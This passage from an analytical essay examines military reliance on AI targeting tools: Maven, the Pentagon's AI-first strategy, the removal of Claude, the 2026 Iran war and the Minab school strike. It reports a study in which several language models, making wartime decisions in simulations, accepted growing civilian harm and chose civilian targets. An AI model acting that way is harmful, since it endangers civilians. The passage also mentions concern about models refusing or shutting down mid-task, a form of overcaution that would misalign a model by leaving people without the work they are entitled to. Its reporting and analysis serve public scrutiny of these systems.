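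Hamas blinded part of Israel's border defenses in 2023, but Israel had wrongly thought an attack unlikely, which is the opposite of panic. The logic fits the weaker side better. In the 2002 war game, Van Riper expected an American invasion, so his estimate of q was close to 1, and waiting would have exposed his missiles to American bombers.

Against an enemy who hides, the stronger side is more likely to escalate out of frustration. It destroys the targets it is surest of, but the enemy keeps fighting. Commanders ask for more targets, and the software can supply them if officers accept weaker evidence or less important people. Suppose the 1,000 most certain names on a list are 95 percent correct and the next 4,000 are 70 percent correct. The first group wrongly includes 50 people, and the second adds another 1,200. Each extension of the list is deliberate, so the escalation is not strictly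 inadvertent, but the campaign may end up far larger than anyone intended at the start.

Drinkall found a similar drift in 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each action was assigned a casualty value, and by this measure the average civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of supplier could affect how many civilian targets are on its list. These models also made the decisions themselves, in wars between states.

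The war in Gaza is the closest real case, if Abraham's sources were right that the Israeli army loosened its rules for choosing targets. After the worst attack in Israel's history, commanders might have loosened them without the software. AI increased the number of targets the staff could produce under the looser rules.

Frustration does not always lead to a wider war. The United States, for example, settled for a limited ceasefire with the Houthis. Militaries also expanded their range of targets before they had AI, and sometimes this worked. In Kosovo, the threat of heavier bombing helped NATO win.

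### Better information as a brake

Defenders of decision-support software can answer that leaders panic when they know too little. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss concluded that a few more moments of radar data would probably have saved the aircraft. In a larger crisis, software that monitors an enemy's bases could show that no attack is coming.

A similar calculation shows how large this benefit could be. Suppose a dependent force has a threshold of 1/3, and its leaders think there is a 40 percent chance that the enemy is about to strike, so they have reason to attack. Suppose they then get a system that detects 90 percent of real preparations and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there are none. If the system raises no alarm, the chance of an enemy strike falls, by Bayes' rule, from 40 percent to 7 percent. That is below the threshold, so the leaders no longer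 have reason to attack.

By contrast, if the leaders began with a 5 percent estimate, one alarm would raise it to 32 percent, just short of the threshold. They would also have to trust the system's error rates. If the enemy holds exercises of a kind missing from the training data, the false alarm rate might rise to 30 percent, and the true chance of an attack after an alarm would be only 14 percent. The leaders would still believe it was 32 percent, and one more piece of bad news could raise their estimate past the threshold. With a force that could fight on without its network, and a threshold of 2/3, they could wait for a second report.

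## The Pentagon's AI-first policy and its means of fighting without AI, 2025 to 2026

American forces' ability to keep fighting without their networks depends largely on what their leaders tell them to buy and practice. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, set out the details in a six-page strategy.

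### What Hegseth ordered

The strategy launched seven projects. Agent Network, the one most similar to Maven, is developing AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

Hegseth also ordered the department to field new models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. New AI contracts must allow "any lawful use."

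Hegseth's main argument is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He also expects soldiers to find faults by using the tools, so he wants their feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt." According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, holds that the department has long used too little AI.

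The war in Ukraine supports part of this, because a model that waits months for certification there may be out of date on arrival.

But developers can learn from use only if someone notices a fault and tells them. In March 2026, Defense One reported that Anthropic could not see how the military was using its models. The company learned only afterward that the military had used them to help plan the January 3 raid into Venezuela. One Anthropic official worried most that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists. Soldiers also can't report faults they don't see, such as when a staff bombs a decoy and records a destroyed launcher.

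### The case for waiting

A few weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, warned against redesigning the armed forces around AI. Plummer, a former Army officer who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the idea with the "Pentomic" Army of the 1950s, which replaced regiments with small, dispersed battle groups meant for nuclear war. The groups proved too small for long fighting, and nuclear weapons politically unusable. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning its units around automated and unmanned vehicles, then canceled the program after spending tens of billions of dollars on technology that never matured.

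Plummer chose cases that failed, and the Army can remove software from a headquarters more easily than it can rebuild regiments. It loses that advantage if it has meanwhile reassigned the people who used to do the work by hand.

Like Hegseth, Plummer wants more field trials and wants the military to use AI now for logistics and intelligence analysis. But Plummer would keep a system out of the kill chain until an independent team had tried to break it with deception, jamming and cyberattacks, while Hegseth would give it to soldiers early and fix it while they use it. Plummer's rule would be hard to apply to Maven, which analyzes intelligence and produces target lists on the same screen.

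### When the link goes down

*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. Daniels also thinks AI can help in these conditions, because some systems can keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator, and decision-support tools can help a staff piece together a partial picture. Companies that sell AI helped fund the report, though the council says it controls the content.

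If a command post loses its link while hunting the launcher beside the farm, the map on the screen may look unchanged, because the local computer has stored it. But the post receives no new satellite images, intercepts or reports from other units. It also can't pass on what its own troops see or reach a language model that runs in a distant data center.

The stored position also goes out of date quickly. A launcher that drives off at v kilometers an hour could, after t hours, be anywhere in an area of up to

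π × (v × t)²

Something moving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 79 square kilometers after ten minutes and 314 after twenty. Roads and terrain reduce the area, but in open country doubling the delay quadruples it.

A computer at the post can replace some of the lost processing by running a detection model on video from the unit's own drone and using a smaller language model to summarize radio reports. The cheap guidance modules on Ukrainian drones show that useful AI can run without a link.

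Local computing can't replace the missing data, though. If the post had been checking its drone video against a radar image from elsewhere, it would now have only one sensor. In the earlier example with 400 decoys, losing the second sensor cut the share of correct flags from 84 to 53 percent. Even with the local software working as designed, the staff would be choosing from a much worse list. The screen should therefore show how old each item is and which sources have stopped sending data.

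### Removing Claude from Maven

An army can lose a supplier without enemy action. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Its model, Claude, was the only large language model publicly known to run there until early 2026.

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. He allowed six months to switch to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

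*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the military kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

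Installing a different model is quick, but Scientific American found that the work around it is slow. A new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Engineers have to disconnect Claude from each tool that uses it and rebuild the connection for the replacement. People who spent months learning which of Claude's answers to double-check have to start again. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, worried that they would watch for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If so, Hegseth's 30-day rule has a drawback, because users have to relearn what to check with every new model.

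Michael said on September 10 that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The removal therefore took about seven months, long enough for about five generations of equipment at the pace of change in Ukraine in early 2025.

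Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and he gave no test results.

The courts have split over the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting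 of Anthropic*). That concern is reasonable, given the content filter that interrupted the MA-Bench tests, although in this dispute the government removed a model that was still running.

The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on its AI supplier, because it needed months to change models despite a large budget and a direct order from the president. It doesn't show how well staff would cope without a model, since the Pentagon kept Claude running while it prepared the replacements. Claude was also only one layer of Maven. Kahn described it as a kind of chatbot on top of other software, with no connection to weapons, so the map and the image detectors would have kept working if Claude had suddenly become unavailable.

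### What a second supplier adds

Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any company can fall behind its rivals. Using two suppliers would reduce the risk of being left without a model. If each has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 percent.

However, Maven's language models all run inside software from one company, Palantir, so a failure or dispute there could cut off every model at once. Hegseth's strategy addresses this by requiring AI systems to have open interfaces, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. That requirement deserves more credit than the parts of the strategy that drew attention. But it would not help a command post with no communications link, and two models may well misread the same decoy.

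### Radios, drills and sextants

The best evidence for backup communications comes from Zikim, the Israeli base that kept its radios and phones and held out on October 7, 2023, though the attack there may have been weaker. A basic radio can carry enough to keep units under command, such as orders, warnings and a few coordinates, but it can't carry the data from Maven's 179 sources that gives them the full picture.

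Manual skills can replace single functions. If GPS fails, a navigator with a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables can find a ship's position from the stars to within a mile or two on a clear night. That is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. In a targeting cell, the equivalent skills are reading imagery by eye and plotting reports on a paper map. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on "digital friction", recommends keeping such skills alongside digital ones, but it bases its argument on past and present wars rather than on trials of units that kept them.

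Skill alone can't make up for a shortage of staff. Using Maven, 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Working by hand, they would produce about 1 percent of that output, assuming each did as much as one member of the old cell. A realistic fallback plan would have to specify which few targets matter most or where the extra staff would come from.

Drills without the network are the obvious way to keep manual skills alive, but current incentives discourage them. One official told Vincent that members of the official's team must run all work through AI at least once before presenting it. The rule is meant to make people learn the tools, but a staff that always follows it never practices without them. Hegseth's funding review puts similar pressure on commanders, who may risk their budget by planning an exercise without AI.

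His wording does allow a better drill, in which the staff start with AI and lose it partway through without warning. They would have to notice the failure as well as work around it.

### Cuts to the testing office

Hostile testing has stronger experimental support than drills, because it exposed the weakness in KataGo that years of ordinary play had not revealed. The testers also need to be independent, unlike the command that ran Millennium Challenge, which was testing its own concepts.

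The Pentagon's independent tester is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth told the office to cut its staff and drop any function the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and too little expertise for some programs.

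Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress who want the cuts reversed, which draws these figures from GAO:

| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row is calculated from the other two and leaves out military staff and contractors, but Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. GAO noted that several factors had shortened the list. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track program for getting new equipment to troops. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls."

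Hegseth estimated in his order that it would save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

Developers and the individual services run their own tests, so none of this proves that AI tools are reaching soldiers untested. But testing AI takes more expertise than testing most equipment, and Michael's department acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods are still emerging.

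### Measuring dependence

Hegseth's strategy calls for measures of how quickly the military adopts AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. A unit could score well on all of these and still be helpless without the software. A fair test of dependence would give the same staff similar tasks with the system, without it, and with a corrupted version to which an independent team had secretly added decoys, old positions or false reports.

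Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment came close to this design, with scores of 71.0 percent when the assistant was right, 45.8 percent without it and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. If p is the share of puzzles on which the assistant is right, having it beats working alone when

71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) > 45.8

which is true when p is above about 36 percent. By that standard even a mediocre assistant is worth having. But the people who worked alone had not spent months relying on the assistant and then lost it. An army would need to test people who had, and compare them with a staff that kept practicing by hand.

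The numbers below are invented, to show how such a comparison might come out:

| Real launchers identified, out of 100 | With the system | Without it | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell that also drills by hand | 85 | 55 | 50 |
| Cell that always uses the system | 90 | 25 | 15 |

If the commander needs at least 50, only the second cell is dependent. Yet that cell would win any contest held with working software, because it spends all its training time using it. A real test would also have to count decoys and farm trucks wrongly listed as launchers.

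Depending on AI can still be reasonable. The second cell finds five more launchers on each day the system works and 30 fewer on each day it is down, so if outages are the only problem, it does better on average as long as the system works more than six days in seven. Many low-technology enemies could not cause outages that often, but they might not need to if they can choose the day. Hamas attacked Israel's cameras and cell towers in the first minutes of its assault, when the soldiers behind the fence most needed to see what was coming.

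## The Iran war since February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Hegseth had signed his AI-first strategy seven weeks earlier, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before. Iran could fire ballistic missiles across the region, but it protected them by simple means such as tunnels, caves and trucks that drove away after each launch. In the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the oil the world uses, it had mines, cruise missiles, cheap drones and a large fleet of small boats.

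### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan. The joint attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. By early April it had also killed Ali Larijani, the head of Iran's National Security Council.

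CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 targets by April 6, the 38th day, and counted more than 155 damaged or destroyed vessels. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* gave 5,500 targets for March 11. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, gave 12,300 for about April 1. The differences between these totals show the campaign slowing down:

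| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 to March 11 | 5,500 | About 460 |
| March 12 to about April 1 | 6,800 | About 320 |
| About April 2 to April 6 | 700 | About 140 |

The totals are rounded, so the last row is approximate. Central Command may have been running short of good targets or long-range weapons, or it may have been holding back before the April ceasefire.

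*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders used Maven, software that identified the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested a route. Officers could ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the software could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that with AI, work that once took hours or days now took seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

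Maven made the campaign much faster, but the quality of its target list depended on earlier human work. The United States had been preparing plans and target lists for a war with Iran for decades, a former senior defense official told The Washington Post. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and people familiar with the planning said many locations came from Israeli intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts can be true, because software can select and rank a site that an analyst entered years before.

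The military used a second language model. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported in June that the administration, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centers in a lawsuit, had told the court that xAI's Grok supported strikes on Iran.

Some of the best evidence that AI made the force stronger comes from threat warnings for aircrews, not target lists. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the delay in getting a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An Iranian missile truck driving at 30 kilometers an hour could travel 10 to 15 kilometers during the old delay, but only about 25 meters during the new one. Mistakes also do less harm in this task, since a false warning usually just makes a pilot take a detour, while a strike on a false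 target can kill people on the ground. The figures are Conley's own account of a tool his force uses, but even a much smaller improvement would help aircrews.

Iranian fire also fell sharply. On March 19, Hegseth said that ballistic missile and drone attacks on American forces were both down 90 percent since the start of the war. As with the Scuds in 1991, the drop does not show how many launchers Iran had lost.

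### What survived underground

American intelligence agencies soon concluded that much of Iran's arsenal had survived. Britzky and colleagues reported the agencies' estimates from about five weeks into the war. A month later, The New York Times obtained newer estimates, which The Irish Times published in *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

| | Early April | Early May |
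|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile launchers | About half intact | About 70% still fielded |
| Missiles | "A large number" | About 70% of the prewar stockpile |
| One-way attack drones | About half, or thousands | Not given |
| Underground missile sites | Not given | About 90% partly or fully operational |
| Missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz | Not given | 30 of 33 usable again |

In April, Israeli officials gave a lower figure for launchers, 20 to 25 percent. Much of the difference arose because Israel left out launchers trapped in caves and tunnels, which the American count may have included. If the two countries otherwise agreed, 20 to 25 percent of Iran's prewar launchers could still fire and another 25 to 30 percent were intact but trapped behind rubble. Israel's count was then the better measure of what Iran could fire at the time, and the American count was the better guide to what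 it could fire later if it could dig out the trapped launchers.

Annika Ganzeveld, who follows the region for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, told Britzky and colleagues that the United States and Israel were increasingly bombing tunnel entrances and the bulldozers that Iranian crews used to reopen them. By May the crews had still restored access to most of the sites. Digging may not explain the whole rise from half to 70 percent, though. If the April count already included the buried launchers, either that count was too low or Iran had repaired damaged launchers or built new ones.

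The administration rejected these estimates. Trump had said on March 9 that Iran had "nothing left in a military sense," and Hegseth said on April 8 that its military would be "combat-ineffective for years to come." Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the April report "completely wrong." In May a White House spokesperson said that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional" or speaking for the Revolutionary Guard, the force that controls most of Iran's missiles. The White House had said in April that attacks were down 90 percent and that two-thirds of Iran's arms production facilities were damaged or destroyed. Those figures are consistent with the intelligence, since a country can lose factories and launch fewer attacks while most of its missiles remain in tunnels.

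The leaked estimates come from anonymous officials, and intelligence agencies can misjudge what is inside a mountain. The estimates are also seven months old and predate the summer's heavy fighting, so they are a poor guide to what Iran has today. But Iran has kept firing at ships ever since, which would be hard to explain if the administration's account were right.

### Bombs, priorities and moving trucks

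Iran's arsenal survived for several reasons, and AI has little to do with most of them.

The first was a shortage of bombs. Officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep a reserve for possible wars with North Korea and China. Planners therefore chose to seal many of the tunnel entrances instead of destroying the missiles inside. Better targeting information would not have fixed this shortage. Stocks of other weapons were also falling. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year, and over 1,300 Patriot interceptors, more than two years of production.

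Commanders had also given priority to weapons that could reach American allies, which is partly why the coastal cruise missiles that threaten ships in the strait were largely intact in April. That choice had heavy consequences once the fighting moved to the strait. People decide what counts as important when software ranks targets, and Goldfarb and Lindsay would call this a matter of judgment.

Moving launchers are the part of the problem that better AI could help with. Britzky and colleagues' sources said Iranian crews had fired and driven off before anyone could track them, much as the Houthis had done in Yemen. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The newspaper also quoted an interviewee from Ukraine's drone industry who said automatic targeting catches less than half of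 targets because the rest are camouflaged. Maven has changed since 2024, so these figures are better evidence of where such systems struggle than of how Maven performed in Iran.

The official total of 13,000 targets struck does not distinguish between these causes. A sealed tunnel entrance and a destroyed missile store can each count as one target. CENTCOM's fact sheet gives no figures for how many targets were destroyed, hit twice or later found to be decoys. NATO eventually published such a breakdown for its tank claims in Kosovo. Without one for Iran, outsiders can't tell how much false targets inflated the total.

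### The target list runs short

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports, citing sources quoted by the news site Axios, that by July Cooper had told the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted." If the May estimates were roughly right, Central Command was running out of targets while Iran still had most of its missiles.

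A target list contains what an army has found and is able to attack. A missile deep in a mountain may be missing from the list because no sensor has detected it, or because the bombs that could reach it are reserved for another war. An army can therefore attack every target on its list while the enemy still has many of its weapons.

O'Connor compares Cooper's report with similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. Neither had software like Maven, so the problem is much older than AI. Faster targeting probably brings it on sooner, because an air force that strikes hundreds of sites a day uses up the easy targets in weeks. Commanders can then stop, bomb the same sites again once the enemy has repaired them, or accept weaker evidence for new targets, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

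### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The military's preliminary inquiry found that they were probably American. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death tolls range from about 150 to the 182 claimed by Iranian state media, which say 168 of the dead were children. Two accounts based on American reporting put the number of children killed at 120 and at least 123.

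The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show that a wall and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated its entry.

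That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab.

Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

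### How far AI was to blame for Minab

According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was more probably "human error in wartime." Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. The former defense official who spoke to The Washington Post said they would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list before Maven came into use.

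In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of the investigation, that Maven helped staff build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, because the investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, has a similar headline and also describes heavy use of Maven as a contributing factor.

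Another cause was a lack of people to do the checking. Under Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, though, it gave Maven a new function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change suggests that software could have helped to prevent the strike, although it doesn't prove that the old version was defective. To help prevent such strikes, some targeting experts also want an automatic comparison with public maps such as Google Earth, which might have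 revealed the play area.

The Minab strike involved no Iranian deception, so it provides little evidence of how well low-technology tricks work against AI. Sensors had recorded a school, and one analyst had recognized it. The failures were in the links between the Pentagon's databases and in the decision to go ahead without fresh checks. If some staff assumed that Maven would catch an outdated entry, they made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. Minab may be the war's best evidence for the overconfidence claim, but that evidence comes from secondhand accounts of a review that the Pentagon has not released.

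The target list was so long that it was likely to contain such an error. Even if 99 percent of the entries had been correct, about ten of the first day's 1,000 targets and 130 of the 13,000 would have been wrong. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told The Washington Post that the biggest challenge is supplying a model with current and accurate data. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

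### An investigation without published findings

The Pentagon still had not released its findings on the school strike in late November, O'Connor reported. According to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April, and Central Command had held it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a formal demand for it on July 13. The Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Trump first suggested that Iran might be responsible. In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that there could ever be "a conclusive report."

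Battle damage assessment normally has three stages. The first two, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had asked them to. Cohen's sources linked the delay to a dispute in 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. Another official told Cohen that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took so long because the failures went back years.

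Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran. That secrecy hinders the quick feedback that Hegseth's AI strategy depends on. Palantir did change Maven after Minab, so some of the lesson was applied. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI can't know whether the tools are making things better or worse.

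### The fight for the Strait of Hormuz

The April ceasefire led to a deal in June. Turse (2026), in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, argued that the deal only restored the prewar situation, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear agreement. It did not hold for long, and on July 7 Iran fired on three commercial ships near the strait. An American official called this a "gross violation" of the two countries' memorandum, according to Brown and Harvey (2026) in *Iran strikes three vessels near Strait of Hormuz*. The fighting peaked over the summer. Iran blocked the strait to shipping, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

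On October 25 Central Command's Cooper flew over the strait and declared it "free and clear of Iranian sea mines." He has also said that more than 4,000 commercial vessels crossed safely under American protection in recent months.

Political Wire's *Iran Strikes Ships and U.S. Drones in Hormuz* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of December 2 that the fighting had reached its highest intensity since the summer. In the second half of November, Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 commercial ships trying to leave under American protection and left some adrift.

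Both sides' figures can be accurate. If the 4,000 crossings were spread evenly over four months, about 560 of them fell between November 14 and the end of the month, and 15 hits would mean slightly under 3 percent of ships were struck. Most ships would get through, as Cooper says, but a ship that made ten such trips would have roughly a one in four chance of being hit, which is enough to keep many owners away. Iran can therefore keep the strait half closed without sinking the American fleet or even most of the tankers.

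Small boats have played a less direct part than their reputation suggests, as was also the case in Van Riper's attack in 2002. In April the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which is separate from Iran's regular navy, still had hundreds or possibly thousands of small boats and unmanned vessels, but the recent damage has come mainly from drones, missiles and mines. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that at least two tankers caught fire that week after hitting mines laid by the Guard's navy. Cooper maintained that the main shipping lanes were free of mines. Iran's navy has claimed at least one tanker fire in the eastern part of the strait, but Iranian claims do not always match the records of international maritime agencies.

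Iran has also been destroying American sensors. The United States has lost 69 large drones since the war began, eight of them in November, equal to about a quarter of its Reaper fleet. Stephen N R's *Hormuz turns into war zone* puts their cost at more than $1.38 billion and the price of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000. One American drone costs as much as 400 to 1,000 Shaheds. The two do different jobs, so the comparison shows only how expensive it is for the United States to keep watching the strait. Parnell called most of the New York Times report inaccurate but did not say which parts.

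These losses partly support the fragility claim, because Maven needs video and Iran keeps shooting down the aircraft that supply it. But the claim also requires that the force do much worse without those aircraft, and so far the Pentagon has filled the gaps with drones from other regions. American forces also still intercept about a dozen Iranian drones over the strait on an average day. The transfers leave other commands with fewer drones, which could matter more in a war with China than it does in the Gulf.

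In the second half of November, American aircraft repeatedly bombed air defenses and missile launch sites along the Iranian coast. Officials told The New York Times that the strikes had not reduced the attacks on shipping. Some of those sites are probably among the 30 that Iran had reopened by May.

### Newsweek's charge and Central Command's answer

According to Brennan, Cooper holds that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. O'Connor argues in *Newsweek* that the administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems and that no conclusive victory is in sight.

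Much of the disagreement comes from the word "degrade." In early April, Parnell had described the objectives in stronger terms, which are easier to check:

| Objective, according to Parnell | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missile arsenal | About 70% of missiles and launchers remained in May |
| Annihilate its navy | The regular navy was largely destroyed; the Revolutionary Guard's kept about half its capability |
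| Destroy its armed proxies | Ganzeveld listed them in April among the threats that remained |
| Ensure it can never get a nuclear weapon | The June deal contained no nuclear agreement |

Iran is weaker than it was in February, having lost its leader, most of its regular navy and much of its industry. The campaign met Cooper's standard for success but not Parnell's, which is the fairer test because he set it while the bombing was still going on.

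O'Connor's evidence does not support the word "betrayed" in his title. He writes that former officials thought the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. His main critic, the former State Department official Steven Feldstein, blames leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory." A targeting system can count the sites an air force has hit, but it cannot predict whether hitting more of them will make Iran's government give in. Mattis thought nobody could make that kind of prediction. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, places the war in a longer line of failures by strategic air power, with AI as the newest addition.

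It is harder to show that AI caused the leaders' mistake. Israel expected precise bombing to force Hezbollah to accept its terms in 2006, long before it had Gospel or Lavender, and Trump might well have declared victory after any impressive week of bombing. AI did make the week's bombing more impressive by helping the military strike 1,000 targets in a day, a figure its leaders often announced. That plausibly supports the overconfidence claim, but the link rests on critics' judgment, since nobody outside the government knows what Trump and Hegseth were told to expect.

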